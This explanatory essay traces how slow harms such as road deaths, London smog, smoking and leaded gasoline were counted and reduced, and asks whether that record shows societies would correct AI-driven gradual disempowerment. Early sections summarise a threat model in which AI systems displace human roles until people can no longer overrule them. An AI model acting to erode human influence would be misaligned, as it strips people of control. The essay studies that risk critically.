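# Slow-Onset Harms That Incremental Reform Corrected, and Whether AI-Driven Disempowerment Would Be Like Them

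## Slow harms, gradual reform and the argument from past successes

Some harms build up over decades, then shrink just as slowly as governments, companies and the public take one limited measure after another. Deaths on American roads are among the best documented. According to *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, from the US non-profit National Safety Council, 18.65 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate. By 2023 the rate had fallen 93%, to 1.38. Workplace deaths, lead pollution from gasoline, smoking and urban air pollution followed roughly the same pattern.

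These histories are also used in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that people will gradually lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures as AI systems take over the work that people now do. A natural reply is that societies have noticed and reduced slow dangers before, so they would probably do it again. How far the record supports that reply depends on what the terms mean and on what happened in the earlier cases.

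The 93% is a fall in the *fatality rate*, or deaths per mile driven. The number of deaths rose. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), the official US series, lists 17,870 deaths in 1923 and 40,901 in 2023, when Americans drove about 38 times as far. Its rate fell from 21.02 to 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council's rates differ somewhat but also fell by more than 90%. Counting rules explain part of the recent gap, since the council includes deaths within a year of a crash and the federal series includes only those within 30 days.

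### Slow harms and their correction

A *slow-onset harm*, or slow harm, is damage that builds up over years or decades, with no single starting point. The idea comes from disaster research. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), a glossary from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), distinguishes disasters that emerge gradually, such as drought or sea-level rise, from those triggered by a quick or unexpected event, such as an earthquake or a chemical explosion.

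The glossary classes transport accidents as sudden, and a single crash does take only a second or two. The opening example is still a slow harm because it covers tens of thousands of crashes a year, across a continent and over a century, and no one can identify the day it started.

*Incremental reform* is a series of limited measures, each adjusted based on the results of earlier ones. For example, a city might lower a speed limit, count the crashes for two years, and then rebuild the junctions where people still die.

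A *correction* is a large, lasting fall in a harm, traceable at least partly to deliberate measures. The wartime fall in road deaths fails this test. Deaths dropped by two-fifths, from 38,142 in 1941 to 22,727 in 1943, but miles driven fell by 38% over the same period, and the death rate per mile hardly changed. By 1946 deaths were back above 31,000. A fall can still count as lasting if the harm later rises somewhat. On the National Safety Council's figures, the death rate per mile rose by 15% between 2019 and 2023, which undid only a small part of the century's fall.

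The *correction lag* is the time from the first credible warning of a harm to a large fall in it. Dating either event takes judgement. American road deaths per mile had roughly halved by 1940, but the number of deaths did not begin a lasting fall until after its peak of 55,600 in 1972. These two measures give lags that differ by more than thirty years, so any comparison between harms has to use the same kind of measure for each.

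The *cumulative toll* is the total harm done before and during correction. A falling rate does not show this total. The Federal Highway Administration's yearly counts for 1900 to 2024 add up to about four million traffic deaths.

### Neighbouring cases

Sudden disasters are easier to notice than slow harms. An explosion has a date and a place, investigators can list the dead, and the public knows at once that something has gone wrong. Victims of a slow harm die a few at a time, often of conditions that also have other causes, so someone has to collect the cases before the public can react. Some disaster researchers reject the distinction, arguing that even an earthquake kills through poor housing and other weaknesses that took decades to form. That is a fair point about causes, but the damage still arrives differently, which affects whether anyone notices.

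Smog is a slow harm with sudden episodes. Coal smoke damages lungs winter after winter, but sometimes still air traps it over a city for a few days and deaths jump, as they did in London in December 1952. If a government acts after such an episode, we learn little about whether it would have acted on the gradual damage alone, without that warning.

A harm can also fade without reform. Suppose that mining deaths in a district fall to zero because the seam runs out. The miners' families are better off in that respect, but nobody corrected the harm, and people there learned nothing they could use against the next one. To tell whether a reform corrected a harm, a historian needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the reform. Such estimates are always open to argument, and much of the dispute over past successes is about them.

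### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to the hypothesis that AI could cause a new kind of slow harm. The paper starts from why the systems society depends on, mainly the economy, culture and the state, serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably well served. AI that does human work and thinking more cheaply would remove that need, even if no AI rebelled or deceived anyone. *Gradual disempowerment* by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, describes a scenario in which a financial firm adopts AI trading because it beats the competition, politicians adopt AI advisers because they win elections, and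 rivals follow. Later a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price collapses. If people lost influence over one system, they would lose influence over the others too, since economic power shapes politics and culture. *Position* (2025), the version the same researchers published at a machine learning conference, describes the end point as an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence". They class this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It remains a hypothesis, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely this outcome is.

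### The argument from precedent

The reply from history, stated step by step, goes like this:

1. Societies corrected many slow harms.
2. Deliberate incremental reform did much of the correcting.
3. Reform worked because the harms had certain features: people could measure the outcome, they could identify victims, and the opposition was weak or scattered.
4. AI-driven disempowerment would also be slow, and it would share enough of those features.

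So people would probably correct it too, in time.

An *identifiable victim*, in premise 3, is a person or group whom others can name as harmed by a particular cause. The argument relies heavily on this premise. The harm from cigarettes and a change in who runs the economy are both slow, but that similarity is too weak to support a conclusion about the second without some explanation of why reform worked on the first. Premise 2 is necessary for a similar reason. If the old harms shrank because technology and habits happened to change, their decline gives no reason to trust reform. The word "enough" in premise 4 is vague, and a defender would have to say which features a correctable harm must have and which it can lack.

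Published writers tend to defend parts of this argument rather than the whole. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, comes closest to the whole argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. He says they leave out negative feedback, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. His examples range from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries.

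If Jedlička is right, people would notice a loss of influence and fight it, which is much of what a defender of premise 4 needs. But their resistance may not correct the harm, and Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. He expects serious social conflict more than orderly reform, and he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, opposing those who resist. He offers his historical analogies as aids to thinking and does not claim that AI will repeat a particular precedent.

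Narayanan and Kapoor express a milder optimism in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a "normal technology" that should be understood through the history of earlier ones. They list mass job losses in specific occupations, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among its likely risks, and see precedent for these in the exploitation and upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. They judge such risks "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious", and recommend resilience, meaning steps taken in advance that help a society absorb harm when it comes.

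But the same essay raises a problem for arguments from precedent. Insurers can estimate the probability of car accidents because they have a *reference class*, a body of similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI risk has a useful one. They are criticizing numerical forecasts of catastrophe, but the point also applies to reassuring forecasts. Anyone who concludes that people would "probably" correct gradual disempowerment needs to explain why it belongs in the same class as road deaths and smoking.

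The general idea predates the current debate. *Muddling Through* (2014), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, discussed how individuals, institutions and cultures adjust to technological change. 80,000 Hours lists a separate reason for thinking the problem less pressing, which is that advanced AI would itself help people deal with it. That may be true, but it is not an argument from precedent, because nothing comparable helped with leaded gasoline.

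Other writers draw warnings from the same history. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that calls for "evidence-based" policy delayed regulation and protected industry in the disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They want governments to actively gather evidence about AI risks instead of waiting for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites tobacco and oil companies' misrepresentation of critical data as a reason for transparency, but states that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives.

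All four premises are open to dispute. A list compiled by looking for corrected harms leaves out the uncorrected ones, so premise 1 can be true and still be weak evidence about the odds of correction (*survivorship bias*). Against premise 2, other changes may have caused much of the improvement. The official road death rate fell by about three-quarters between 1923 and 1960, yet the CDC, the US public health agency, dates systematic motor-vehicle safety efforts only from the 1960s. Smoking counts against premise 3 because it declined despite a rich and well-organised industry, which suggests that weak opposition is not what the successes had in common. Kulveit and colleagues press the main objection to premise 4, which is that a loss of influence to AI would weaken voting and consumer choice, two of the means by which people correct harms.

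Even if all four premises hold, they do not establish the conclusion's claim that correction will come "in time". For that, the correction lag must be shorter than the interval between the first credible warning and the point after which people can no longer undo the damage. Past cases provide estimates of the lag but mostly not of the deadline, because society as a whole did not face one. A country that loses forty thousand people a year on its roads still has its courts, legislature and statisticians, so it can start reforming in the fiftieth year if it did not in the tenth, although that does not help those who died in between.

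Other slow hazards do have deadlines. UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* says that gradual hazards should be easier to manage than sudden ones, but that people often ignore them while the effects accumulate, sometimes irreversibly. Gradual disempowerment, as those who warn of it describe it, would be this kind of hazard. "Slow" is also relative. A change that takes fifteen years is slow compared with a flood but fast compared with a reform that takes forty. If those were the figures for AI, every premise of the argument from past successes could be true and the correction would still come too late.

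## How counting deaths and injuries made slow harms visible

The correction lag runs from the first credible warning of a slow harm, which usually comes from a table of figures. Before anyone can compile one, officials have to register deaths, record the cause of each and count the people exposed to the danger. They also need a *baseline*, the number of deaths to expect in an ordinary week or year. Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that people could measure the outcome of past harms. They could do so mostly because someone had already built these records, often for other purposes.

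### William Farr and the death registers

England and Wales began registering deaths nationally in 1837. The new General Register Office soon hired William Farr, a doctor turned medical journalist and statistician, who set up a routine system for recording causes of death. From 1841 the office also ran the census, which counted the living people in each occupation, so Farr could compare death rates between occupations for the first time.

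Farr had good figures on cholera but was at first wrong about its cause. The disease killed around 15,000 people in London in 1849, and he took the lower death rates on higher ground as support for the usual theory that foul air spread it. The physician John Snow thought that people swallowed whatever caused it. Snow could test his theory because Farr's office had counted the deaths without first settling what caused them. During the next epidemic, in 1853–54, he used the office's figures to compare the customers of two water companies in south London. Customers of the company that drew its water from a dirtier stretch of the Thames were especially likely to die of cholera. By the epidemic of 1866, Farr had accepted Snow's explanation, and he showed that deaths were extremely high among people supplied from one East London reservoir.

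Journalists soon used the registers to spot unusual mortality. *The Effect of the Frost upon Public Health*, an 1861 notice taken from the London *Observer*, reported that deaths in the capital over one fortnight were more than 700 above the average for the past ten years. The writer blamed the cold, but also described a day of dense fog on which "large numbers of persons were struck down as if shot". Because the cold and fog had come together, no one could tell from the fortnight's total how many deaths each had caused.

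### The Allegheny County survey

American officials were slower to count deaths at work. According to Drudi's *A Century-Long Quest for Meaningful and Accurate Occupational Injury and Illness Statistics* (1997), no law required employers to report injuries to a state authority before the 1890s, and states enforced the later laws poorly. The first systematic survey of workplace deaths in the twentieth century covered only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and its steel mills. Investigators counted 526 deaths there from July 1906 to June 1907, including 195 steelworkers. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* compares that figure of 195 with the 17 steelworkers who died in the whole country in 1997.

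Each of the 526 was an identifiable victim. The survey supplied the total, which few people could have guessed from the news. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed at least 362 coal miners and caused a national outcry. But 2,534 people died in American bituminous coal mines that year, and the eleven worst explosions accounted for only 869 of those deaths. The rest died in accidents that attracted much less attention.

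Statisticians also needed a count of workers to turn such a total into a fatality rate, and national figures that included one came a few years later. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) documented about 23,000 industrial deaths in 1913 in a workforce of 38 million, or 61 per 100,000 workers.

The United States had no reliable national count of deaths at work until 1992. From 1939, the BLS asked employers to report deaths voluntarily, and firms with bad safety records tended to under-report. Fewer than a third of the construction firms in its 1948–49 sample supplied usable figures on deaths. A 1970 law made replies compulsory, but deaths at work are rare enough that a sample survey still estimates them badly. For 1990, the BLS survey estimated 2,900 deaths. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, using death certificates, estimated 5,500 even without Connecticut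 and New York City, and the National Safety Council estimated 10,500.

In 1992 BLS replaced the sample with a census of deaths that draws on up to 25 kinds of document, including death certificates, compensation claims, police reports and news stories. It found 6,217 deaths in its first year, more than twice the bureau's own figure for 1990. The increase came from the new method rather than from deadlier work, since the series based on death certificates, which used one method throughout, fell by 28% between 1980 and 1995. The National Safety Council adopted the census figures from 1992 onward. Its previous estimates had been much higher, so the switch may account for part of the 90% fall in the death rate that its figures show between 1933 and 1997.

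Reform sometimes discouraged counting. During the 1910s many states passed laws to compensate injured workers, and Drudi suggests that these laws may have held back national statistics because many policymakers thought they had largely solved the problem. At a Senate hearing in 1926, Hiram Bingham of Connecticut said his state no longer found it necessary to collect accident statistics because manufacturers now had their own reasons to prevent accidents, but without the statistics nobody could check whether he was right.

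### The London smog and excess deaths

Dense fog covered Greater London from the early morning of Friday 5 December 1952 until the following Tuesday. Doctors mostly certified the extra deaths as bronchitis, pneumonia or heart disease, as they did every winter. To find the toll, statisticians had to estimate *excess deaths*, the deaths above the number expected for that place and season:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

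The observed number of deaths was available within days because London registered deaths weekly. On 19 December, *Smoke-Laden Fog* (Nicol, 1952), a Ministry of Health statement for the medical press, reported that registrations had risen from 2,062 in one week to 4,703 in the next.

Estimating the expected number of deaths takes more judgement. In *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, Logan (1953) did it in two ways. London had 7,841 deaths in the two weeks to 20 December. Doubling the previous week's 2,062 deaths gave an expected 4,124, and so an excess of 3,717. Using the average for the same two weeks in the previous five years gave an expected 3,766 or so, and an excess of about 4,075. Logan settled on an excess of about 4,000.

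Comparisons with other places helped check the cause. The other large towns of England and Wales had 14 million people between them, far more than Greater London, but their deaths rose by only 164 in the week when London's rose by 2,641. The London County Council's medical officer found that deaths in eight south-eastern towns with similar weather but much less smoke rose by about a fifth, from 194 to 230, while London's more than doubled. In central London, deaths from bronchitis rose from 76 to 704 in a week. Suicides and motor accident deaths did not rise, so a registration error is an unlikely explanation.

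The later figure of about 12,000 comes from counting for longer. Deaths in London stayed high for months, and Bell and Davis (2001) extended the count to the end of February 1953 in *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*. Between 21 December and 28 February, 8,275 more people died than in the same weeks a year earlier. Added to Logan's 4,000, that makes roughly 12,000. The cause of these extra 8,275 deaths is disputed, and the Ministry of Health originally suggested influenza.

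A rough calculation suggests that influenza caused too few deaths to explain all 8,275. A general practice in Greater London recorded influenza in 6% of its patients that winter, and its records over twenty years suggest that about 0.2% of cases were fatal. In a population of 8.6 million, those rates give about 1,000 deaths (8.6 million × 0.06 × 0.002). To reach 8,275, about 24% of Londoners would have had to catch influenza and 0.4% of those cases would have had to be fatal. In the practice's worst epidemic of those twenty years, in 1957, 17% of patients caught it. The Ministry's estimate of influenza deaths was much higher, at 5,655 for the first three months of 1953, but it covered all of England and Wales. Even if all of those deaths had happened in London, more than 2,600 of the 8,275 would remain unexplained.

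There is also evidence for influenza. Logan noticed that deaths also rose in early January in the other large towns, which had no comparable fog. The medical officer for Lewisham, whose report is in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, wrote that some infection had been raising the death rate for a week or so before the fog. Doctors also tend to miss influenza deaths. *Indirect Mortality from Influenza* (1890) reports the experience of Jacques Bertillon, head of Paris's statistical department. Paris certified 213 influenza deaths over two winter months in which total deaths ran 5,500 above average. If London's doctors were making the same mistake in 1953, a fatality rate taken from one practice's records could be much too low.

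The estimate of excess deaths also depends on the baseline. The winter of 1951–52 had no influenza epidemic, so comparing the next winter with it counts every influenza death as excess. Modern researchers usually estimate the baseline from many years of data. *1951 Influenza Epidemic, England and Wales, Canada, and the United States* fits a seasonal curve to two decades of monthly deaths to estimate how many deaths would occur in a winter without influenza. This method avoids relying on one unusual year, but it cannot separate deaths caused by influenza from those caused by smoke when both occur in the same weeks.

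On this evidence, 4,000 is a fairly firm figure for deaths from the fog itself. The total of 12,000 assumes that pollution caused all the later excess, so it is better read as an upper estimate. Some of those later deaths may have come from ordinary winter smoke, which stayed above its normal level through January. Bell and Davis found that weekly deaths rose and fell with weekly pollution even after they excluded the week of the smog. This matters more for a study of slow harms than the exact toll, because it suggests that London's air was also killing people in weeks without a major smog.

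### Doll and Hill on smoking

Smoking posed a harder problem because decades pass between the first cigarette and the cancer, but the registers had recorded the deaths. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) begins with the rise in annual lung-cancer deaths in England and Wales from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some experts attributed the rise to better diagnosis, but the statistician Percy Stocks had pointed out that deaths certified as respiratory cancer rose as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. If the increase was real, cigarettes were one possible cause, but car exhaust and dust from tarred roads had also increased over the same period.

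Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill ran a *case-control study*, in which researchers start with people who already have a disease, find similar people who do not, and ask both groups about their past, so they do not have to wait decades for the disease to develop. Between April 1948 and October 1949, interviewers visited patients in twenty London hospitals. For each lung-cancer patient, they also interviewed someone of the same sex and five-year age group who did not have cancer, normally in the same hospital. This gave 709 pairs.

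Almost all the men smoked. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times higher among the cancer patients, although this ratio is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer. The smokers with lung cancer also tended to smoke more, with 26% having most recently smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other smokers.

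The interviewers nearly always knew who was supposed to have lung cancer, and they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Misdiagnoses made it possible to check for this bias, because the interviewers had questioned 209 patients they wrongly believed had lung cancer. These patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations could not explain the result. Doll and Hill also reported one finding that did not fit the link with smoking. Lung-cancer patients were slightly less likely to say they inhaled, though Doll and Hill noted that the difference disappeared in a larger comparison.

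The interviews also recorded how long people had smoked, and 44% of the smokers with lung cancer had smoked for forty years or more. The deaths of the 1940s therefore partly resulted from smoking that began before the First World War. Even if everyone had stopped smoking in 1950, the damage already done would have kept killing people for years.

Doll and Hill then began a *cohort study*, which follows people forward in time. In 1951 the British Medical Association sent all British doctors a questionnaire about smoking, and 34,440 men replied. Researchers could trace doctors through the Medical Register for the rest of their lives (Boyle, 2005, *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort*). The doctors described their smoking before any later diagnosis, so the diagnosis could not distort their memories. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976) covers the first twenty years,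 in which 10,072 of the men died. Among those under 70, cigarette smokers died at about twice the rate of lifelong non-smokers.

After fifty years, Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, could compare yearly lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 men in each group:

| Smoking habit | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 |
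| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 |
| Current cigarette smokers | 249.0 |
| Current smokers of 25 or more a day | 415.2 |

Current cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about 15 times the rate of men who had never smoked, close to what the hospital interviews had suggested half a century earlier.

The long follow-up also showed that the 1950 study had identified the danger correctly but greatly understated its size. Doll and Hill had found no link between smoking and other respiratory diseases, or between smoking and the other cancers they looked at, mainly of the stomach and large bowel. They concluded that the association was specific to lung cancer. By 2005 the cohort data linked smoking to 11 of the 13 cancers in men that the International Agency for Research on Cancer believed smoking could cause. The 1950 study may have missed some of this harm because many of its comparison patients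 were probably in hospital with illnesses that smoking had helped to cause.

### Lead in the blood

Doctors could rarely attribute a death, or even a diagnosis, to lead from car exhaust. But between 1976 and 1980, a government health survey, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II), measured lead in the blood of ordinary Americans, whether or not they were ill. Average blood lead fell in parallel with the amount of lead used in gasoline, according to Bellinger and Bellinger's history of lead poisoning and public policy.

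Two trends that move together are usually weak evidence that one causes the other. Doll and Hill called the simultaneous rise of cigarettes and lung cancer no more than suggestive. The evidence on lead is stronger because it compares amounts of the same substance in fuel and in blood, and the effect did not take decades to appear. A sceptic would need to name another source of lead that had declined on the same schedule. The survey could not show how much harm the lead had done, so that required separate studies of children's health and behaviour.

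For decades before the survey, doctors had also lacked a baseline. Lead exposure was so widespread for much of the twentieth century that, as Bellinger and Bellinger explain, it distorted people's idea of a "normal" blood lead level. A doctor who compared a child with the average was comparing an exposed child with other exposed people. Investigators of the London smog could look at towns that had escaped it, but hardly anyone had escaped lead. The idea that a substance could injure people without visible symptoms was also still new.

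### What the counts miss

A death register shows only the causes that someone has decided to record. *The Mortality from Influenza* (1900) complained that the Registrar-General had not yet put influenza on his list of principal infectious diseases, so his quarterly return gave no direct figure for it. Deaths among people over 60 were 14.2% above the ten-year average, a sign of influenza, but they were recorded under headings such as bronchitis and heart failure.

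Smoking raises the same difficulty, because a death certificate that gives heart disease as the cause does not show whether cigarettes contributed. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains how researchers use lung cancer as a marker instead. They take a country's lung-cancer death rate, subtract the low rate among non-smokers, and treat the rest as a measure of how heavily its people have smoked. They then estimate how many deaths from heart disease, stroke and other illnesses smoking caused. The method needs reliable death certificates and low lung-cancer rates among non-smokers. According to the review, it works for men in northern Mexico but not in the south.

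These estimates give the number of victims but don't identify them. A statistician can say that smog killed about 4,000 Londoners, but not which of the people who died that fortnight would otherwise have lived, so the public had to be persuaded by totals. If premise 3 strictly requires identifiable victims, the smog and much of the harm from smoking do not fit it.

Long delays hide diseases even when the records are good. A fatal fall from a scaffold happens on the employer's premises, but a worker who inhales harmful dust may die thirty years later, after several other jobs. The injury classification that BLS adopted in 1937 captured no occupational illness. When an agency starts looking for illness, the figures can jump partly because more cases are being recorded. Recorded disorders from repeated strain, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, increased elevenfold in the United States between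 1982 and 1994, and the count alone cannot show how much of the increase came from new injuries rather than greater attention to them.

Safety statisticians also disagree about whether to count near misses. Drudi's example is a hammer that falls from a high girder and hits nobody. Some experts would record it, as aviation officials do with near misses, because the same carelessness could kill someone the next day. Others prefer to count only actual injuries and illnesses, which they consider the best guide to a hazard. BLS took that approach, partly because agencies were under pressure to cut costs and paperwork. The resulting figures are cleaner, but they show a danger only after it has hurt someone.

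Some harms also have no obvious unit. Researchers can count deaths and measure lead in blood, but they have no agreed measure of people's influence over an institution, including one run largely by AI. If that influence shrank by a tenth, even a complete set of registers and surveys like these would not record the change.

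## Road deaths: the difference between lower risk and fewer deaths

Road deaths have an obvious unit and more than a century of records. The American death rate per mile has fallen by more than 90% since 1923 while yearly deaths have risen, because the toll depends on how far people drive as well as how dangerous each mile is:

deaths = death rate per mile × miles driven

The table below applies this to five years. The 1923 and 1964 figures come from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the latter from its history of federal road-safety policy, *The Changing Federal Role* (2024). The 1972 figures come from *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, and the 1997 figures from the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999 Motor-Vehicle Safety*. The 2025 figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)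 report *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The mileages for 1923, 1964 and 1997 are deaths divided by the rate, so they are approximate.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 21.02 | 85 | 17,870 |
| 1964 | 5.6 | 850 | 47,700 |
| 1972 | 4.33 | 1,260 | 54,589 |
| 1997 | 1.7 | 2,500 | 41,967 |
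| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 3,324 | 36,640 |

A falling death rate per mile reduces total deaths only if it falls faster than mileage grows. Between 1923 and 1964 the rate fell by 73%, but mileage grew tenfold, so yearly deaths rose to 2.7 times their earlier number. Between 1964 and 2025 the rate fell by 80%, only slightly more, but mileage just quadrupled, and yearly deaths fell by 23%. Deaths fell in the second period and not the first mainly because driving was growing more slowly.

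The CDC history says that Americans drove ten times as many miles at the end of the century as in the mid-1920s. That cannot be right, given the death rates on the same page, which are 18 per 100 million miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. If mileage had risen only tenfold, those rates would imply about 44,000 road deaths in 1925, but the federal count for 1923 was under 18,000. Mileage grew nearly thirtyfold between 1923 and 1997, and probably about twentyfold from 1925. The error matters because a tenfold increase would imply that deaths had fallen slightly, when they had more than doubled since 1923.

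A third measure, deaths per head of population, peaked at 30.8 per 100,000 people in 1937 and stood at 13.4 in 2023, a fall of 56%, according to the National Safety Council. This rate can rise when people drive more, even if each mile is safer. It reflects the average resident's chance of dying on the road in a given year, while the rate per mile is a better guide to the risk of a particular trip.

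The fall in the death rate is a poor basis for estimating how many lives were saved. At the 1964 rate, about 186,000 Americans would have died over the miles driven in 2025, instead of 36,640. But roads that deadly would have put many people off driving. The rate had also fallen a long way before Congress passed the main safety laws, so it might have fallen further without them.

### Haddon and the 1966 safety acts

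By the early 1960s the long fall in the death rate per mile had stopped. In 1962 road deaths reached a record of about 41,000, and the rate rose from 5.2 to 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, then to 5.6 by 1964. A National Safety Council statistician thought that traffic was outgrowing the roads and the programs meant to control it.

FHWA describes the federal government's first measures, which were modest. A 1964 law required certain safety devices in passenger vehicles that the government bought. The resulting standards for 1967 models covered seventeen features, including padded dashboards, seat-belt anchorages and steering columns that absorb an impact. Carmakers could still sell cars without these features to other buyers. Also in 1964, President Johnson ordered a program to fix places with unusually many accidents. In its first year, 33 states planned 182 projects, costing nearly $42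 million. The states widened lanes, put up guardrails and rebuilt junctions.

Officials compared accidents at these places before and after the work and concluded that such repairs could substantially reduce deaths. They were probably right, but such comparisons tend to overstate the benefit, because a junction that has had an exceptionally bad year will usually have fewer accidents the next year even if nobody rebuilds it.

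Two 1966 laws, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act, went much further by letting the federal government set standards for all new vehicles and for highways. They led to a new agency, the National Highway Safety Bureau, which later became NHTSA. Its first director was William Haddon, a public-health doctor who believed that the methods used against disease would also work against injuries.

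Haddon divided a crash into the phases before, during and after it, and looked in each for changes to the person, the vehicle or the road, which gives nine places to intervene. Suppose a driver drifts off a dark bend and hits a pole. Before the crash, street lighting, reflectors along the edge or a law that discouraged the driver from drinking might have kept the car on the road. During the crash, a seat belt, an energy-absorbing steering wheel and a pole that breaks away can each make the impact survivable. Afterwards, the driver's life may depend on the ambulance crew. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from November 2026, cites research in which blood transfusions before arrival at hospital cut deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37%.

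This approach separates the cause of a crash from the best way to prevent a death. People who work on road safety often say that driver error contributes to as many as 90% of road deaths. Even if that is correct, governments should not necessarily direct 90% of their effort at drivers. It may be very hard to stop tired people from driving, but a breakaway pole protects them if they hit it.

The new standards applied to vehicles built after 1968. The CDC calls the results rapid, because deaths per mile and per person were both falling by 1970. The vehicle standards can explain only part of this change. Most vehicles stay in use for well over a decade, so few cars on the road in 1970 were built to the new standards.

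### Seat belts, alcohol and road design

Safety devices take longer to work when people have to choose to use them. New cars had belts from the late 1960s, but in 1981 only about 11% of Americans wore them. States began to make belts compulsory in 1984, and by 1997 use had reached 68%. It mattered whether the law was "primary", which lets police stop a car just for an unworn belt, or "secondary", which requires another reason for the stop. The CDC reports that after a primary law, belt use rises to between 1.5 and 4.3 times its previous level and death rates fall by 13% to 46%. These ranges are too wide for a state to have predicted its own result with much confidence.

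Deaths in crashes involving alcohol fell by 39% between 1982 and 1997, to about 16,000 a year. Tougher laws, stricter policing and a higher drinking age probably all helped. But Americans were also drinking less, which would have reduced drunk driving even without new laws. The records are also weak, because statisticians have to estimate blood-alcohol levels for most of the people in the federal database of fatal crashes. Only about 40% of the drivers, pedestrians and cyclists in it have blood-alcohol results, according to *Analyzing road safety in the United States* (Oster and Strong, 2013).

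Road engineering had some clear successes and some failures. A worldwide review of studies, summarised by Oster and Strong, found that separating streams of traffic, redesigning junctions and calming traffic across whole areas all improved safety. One-way streets and most road markings had no statistically significant effect, and letting drivers turn right at a red light seemed to increase accidents. The CDC, by contrast, lists painted edge and centre lines among the improvements that followed the 1966 acts, and suggests that one-way traffic may have protected pedestrians.

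Counting deaths on only some of the roads a reform affects can also give the wrong answer about whether it saved lives. After 1987, when states raised speed limits on rural interstate highways, deaths on those highways often rose. But the old limit had pushed some drivers onto parallel roads, and when they returned to the interstates, total deaths on the interstates and parallel roads fell.

### How much of the fall came from reform

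Most of the drop in deaths per mile came before the 1966 acts, which is a problem for premise 2. The absolute drop exaggerates the difference between the two periods, because the rate was much higher in the early years, but the proportional figures seem little better for the premise. The rate fell by about 3.2% a year before 1964 and 2.6% a year afterwards.

The 1966 acts may still have helped. Early improvements such as four-wheel brakes, which date from 1924, were easy gains that could be made only once. The rate was also rising when Congress acted, so there is no good reason to assume the earlier trend would have resumed by itself.

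A federal study attributed half of the improvement in death rates between 1960 and 2012 to vehicle safety technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Driver programs, road design, and social and demographic changes each contributed less. Most of the technologies helped people survive crashes rather than avoid them. Not all of the improvement from vehicle technology was due to reform, because carmakers would have adopted some of it without a legal requirement. Oster and Strong, drawing on earlier research, rank driver behaviour as the most important factor and say road engineering has reduced risk more than changes to vehicles.

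Estimates of the lives that a device has saved usually start by comparing similar crashes with and without it. Suppose that belts halve the risk of death in a serious crash and that 10,000 people die in a year while wearing one. Without belts, about 20,000 people would have died in the same crashes, so belts saved about 10,000. More generally, if a device cuts the risk by a fraction *e* and *D* people die despite having it, then

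lives saved = D × e / (1 − e)

The formula assumes that the same people would have crashed in the same way without the device. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged this assumption in 1975. He argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner, so they drive faster or take less care when a car protects them better. Some of the extra crashes would then kill pedestrians, who get no benefit from the driver's seat belt. Peltzman concluded from American data that the federal standards had saved some people inside cars but, because of this effect, had not reduced total deaths.

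Anti-lock brakes are good evidence for his mechanism. They make the car more stable by keeping the wheels turning during hard braking. They clearly work on test tracks, but their effect on safety on real roads has been marginal at best. Studies that Oster and Strong cite suggest that drivers with anti-lock brakes go faster, brake later and set out in worse conditions.

The evidence on seat belts counts against a complete offset. Death rates fell after states passed primary belt laws, and that fall already reflects any extra risks that newly belted drivers took with their own lives. Pedestrian deaths per head also fell by 41% between 1975 and 1997, while belt use rose sharply. Better sidewalks and other changes may have hidden some harm to pedestrians, but so large a fall would be surprising if safer cars had simply moved deaths from drivers to pedestrians. The offset seems to be real but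 partial, and to vary by device, since drivers can feel better brakes every time they stop but notice a collapsible steering column only in a crash.

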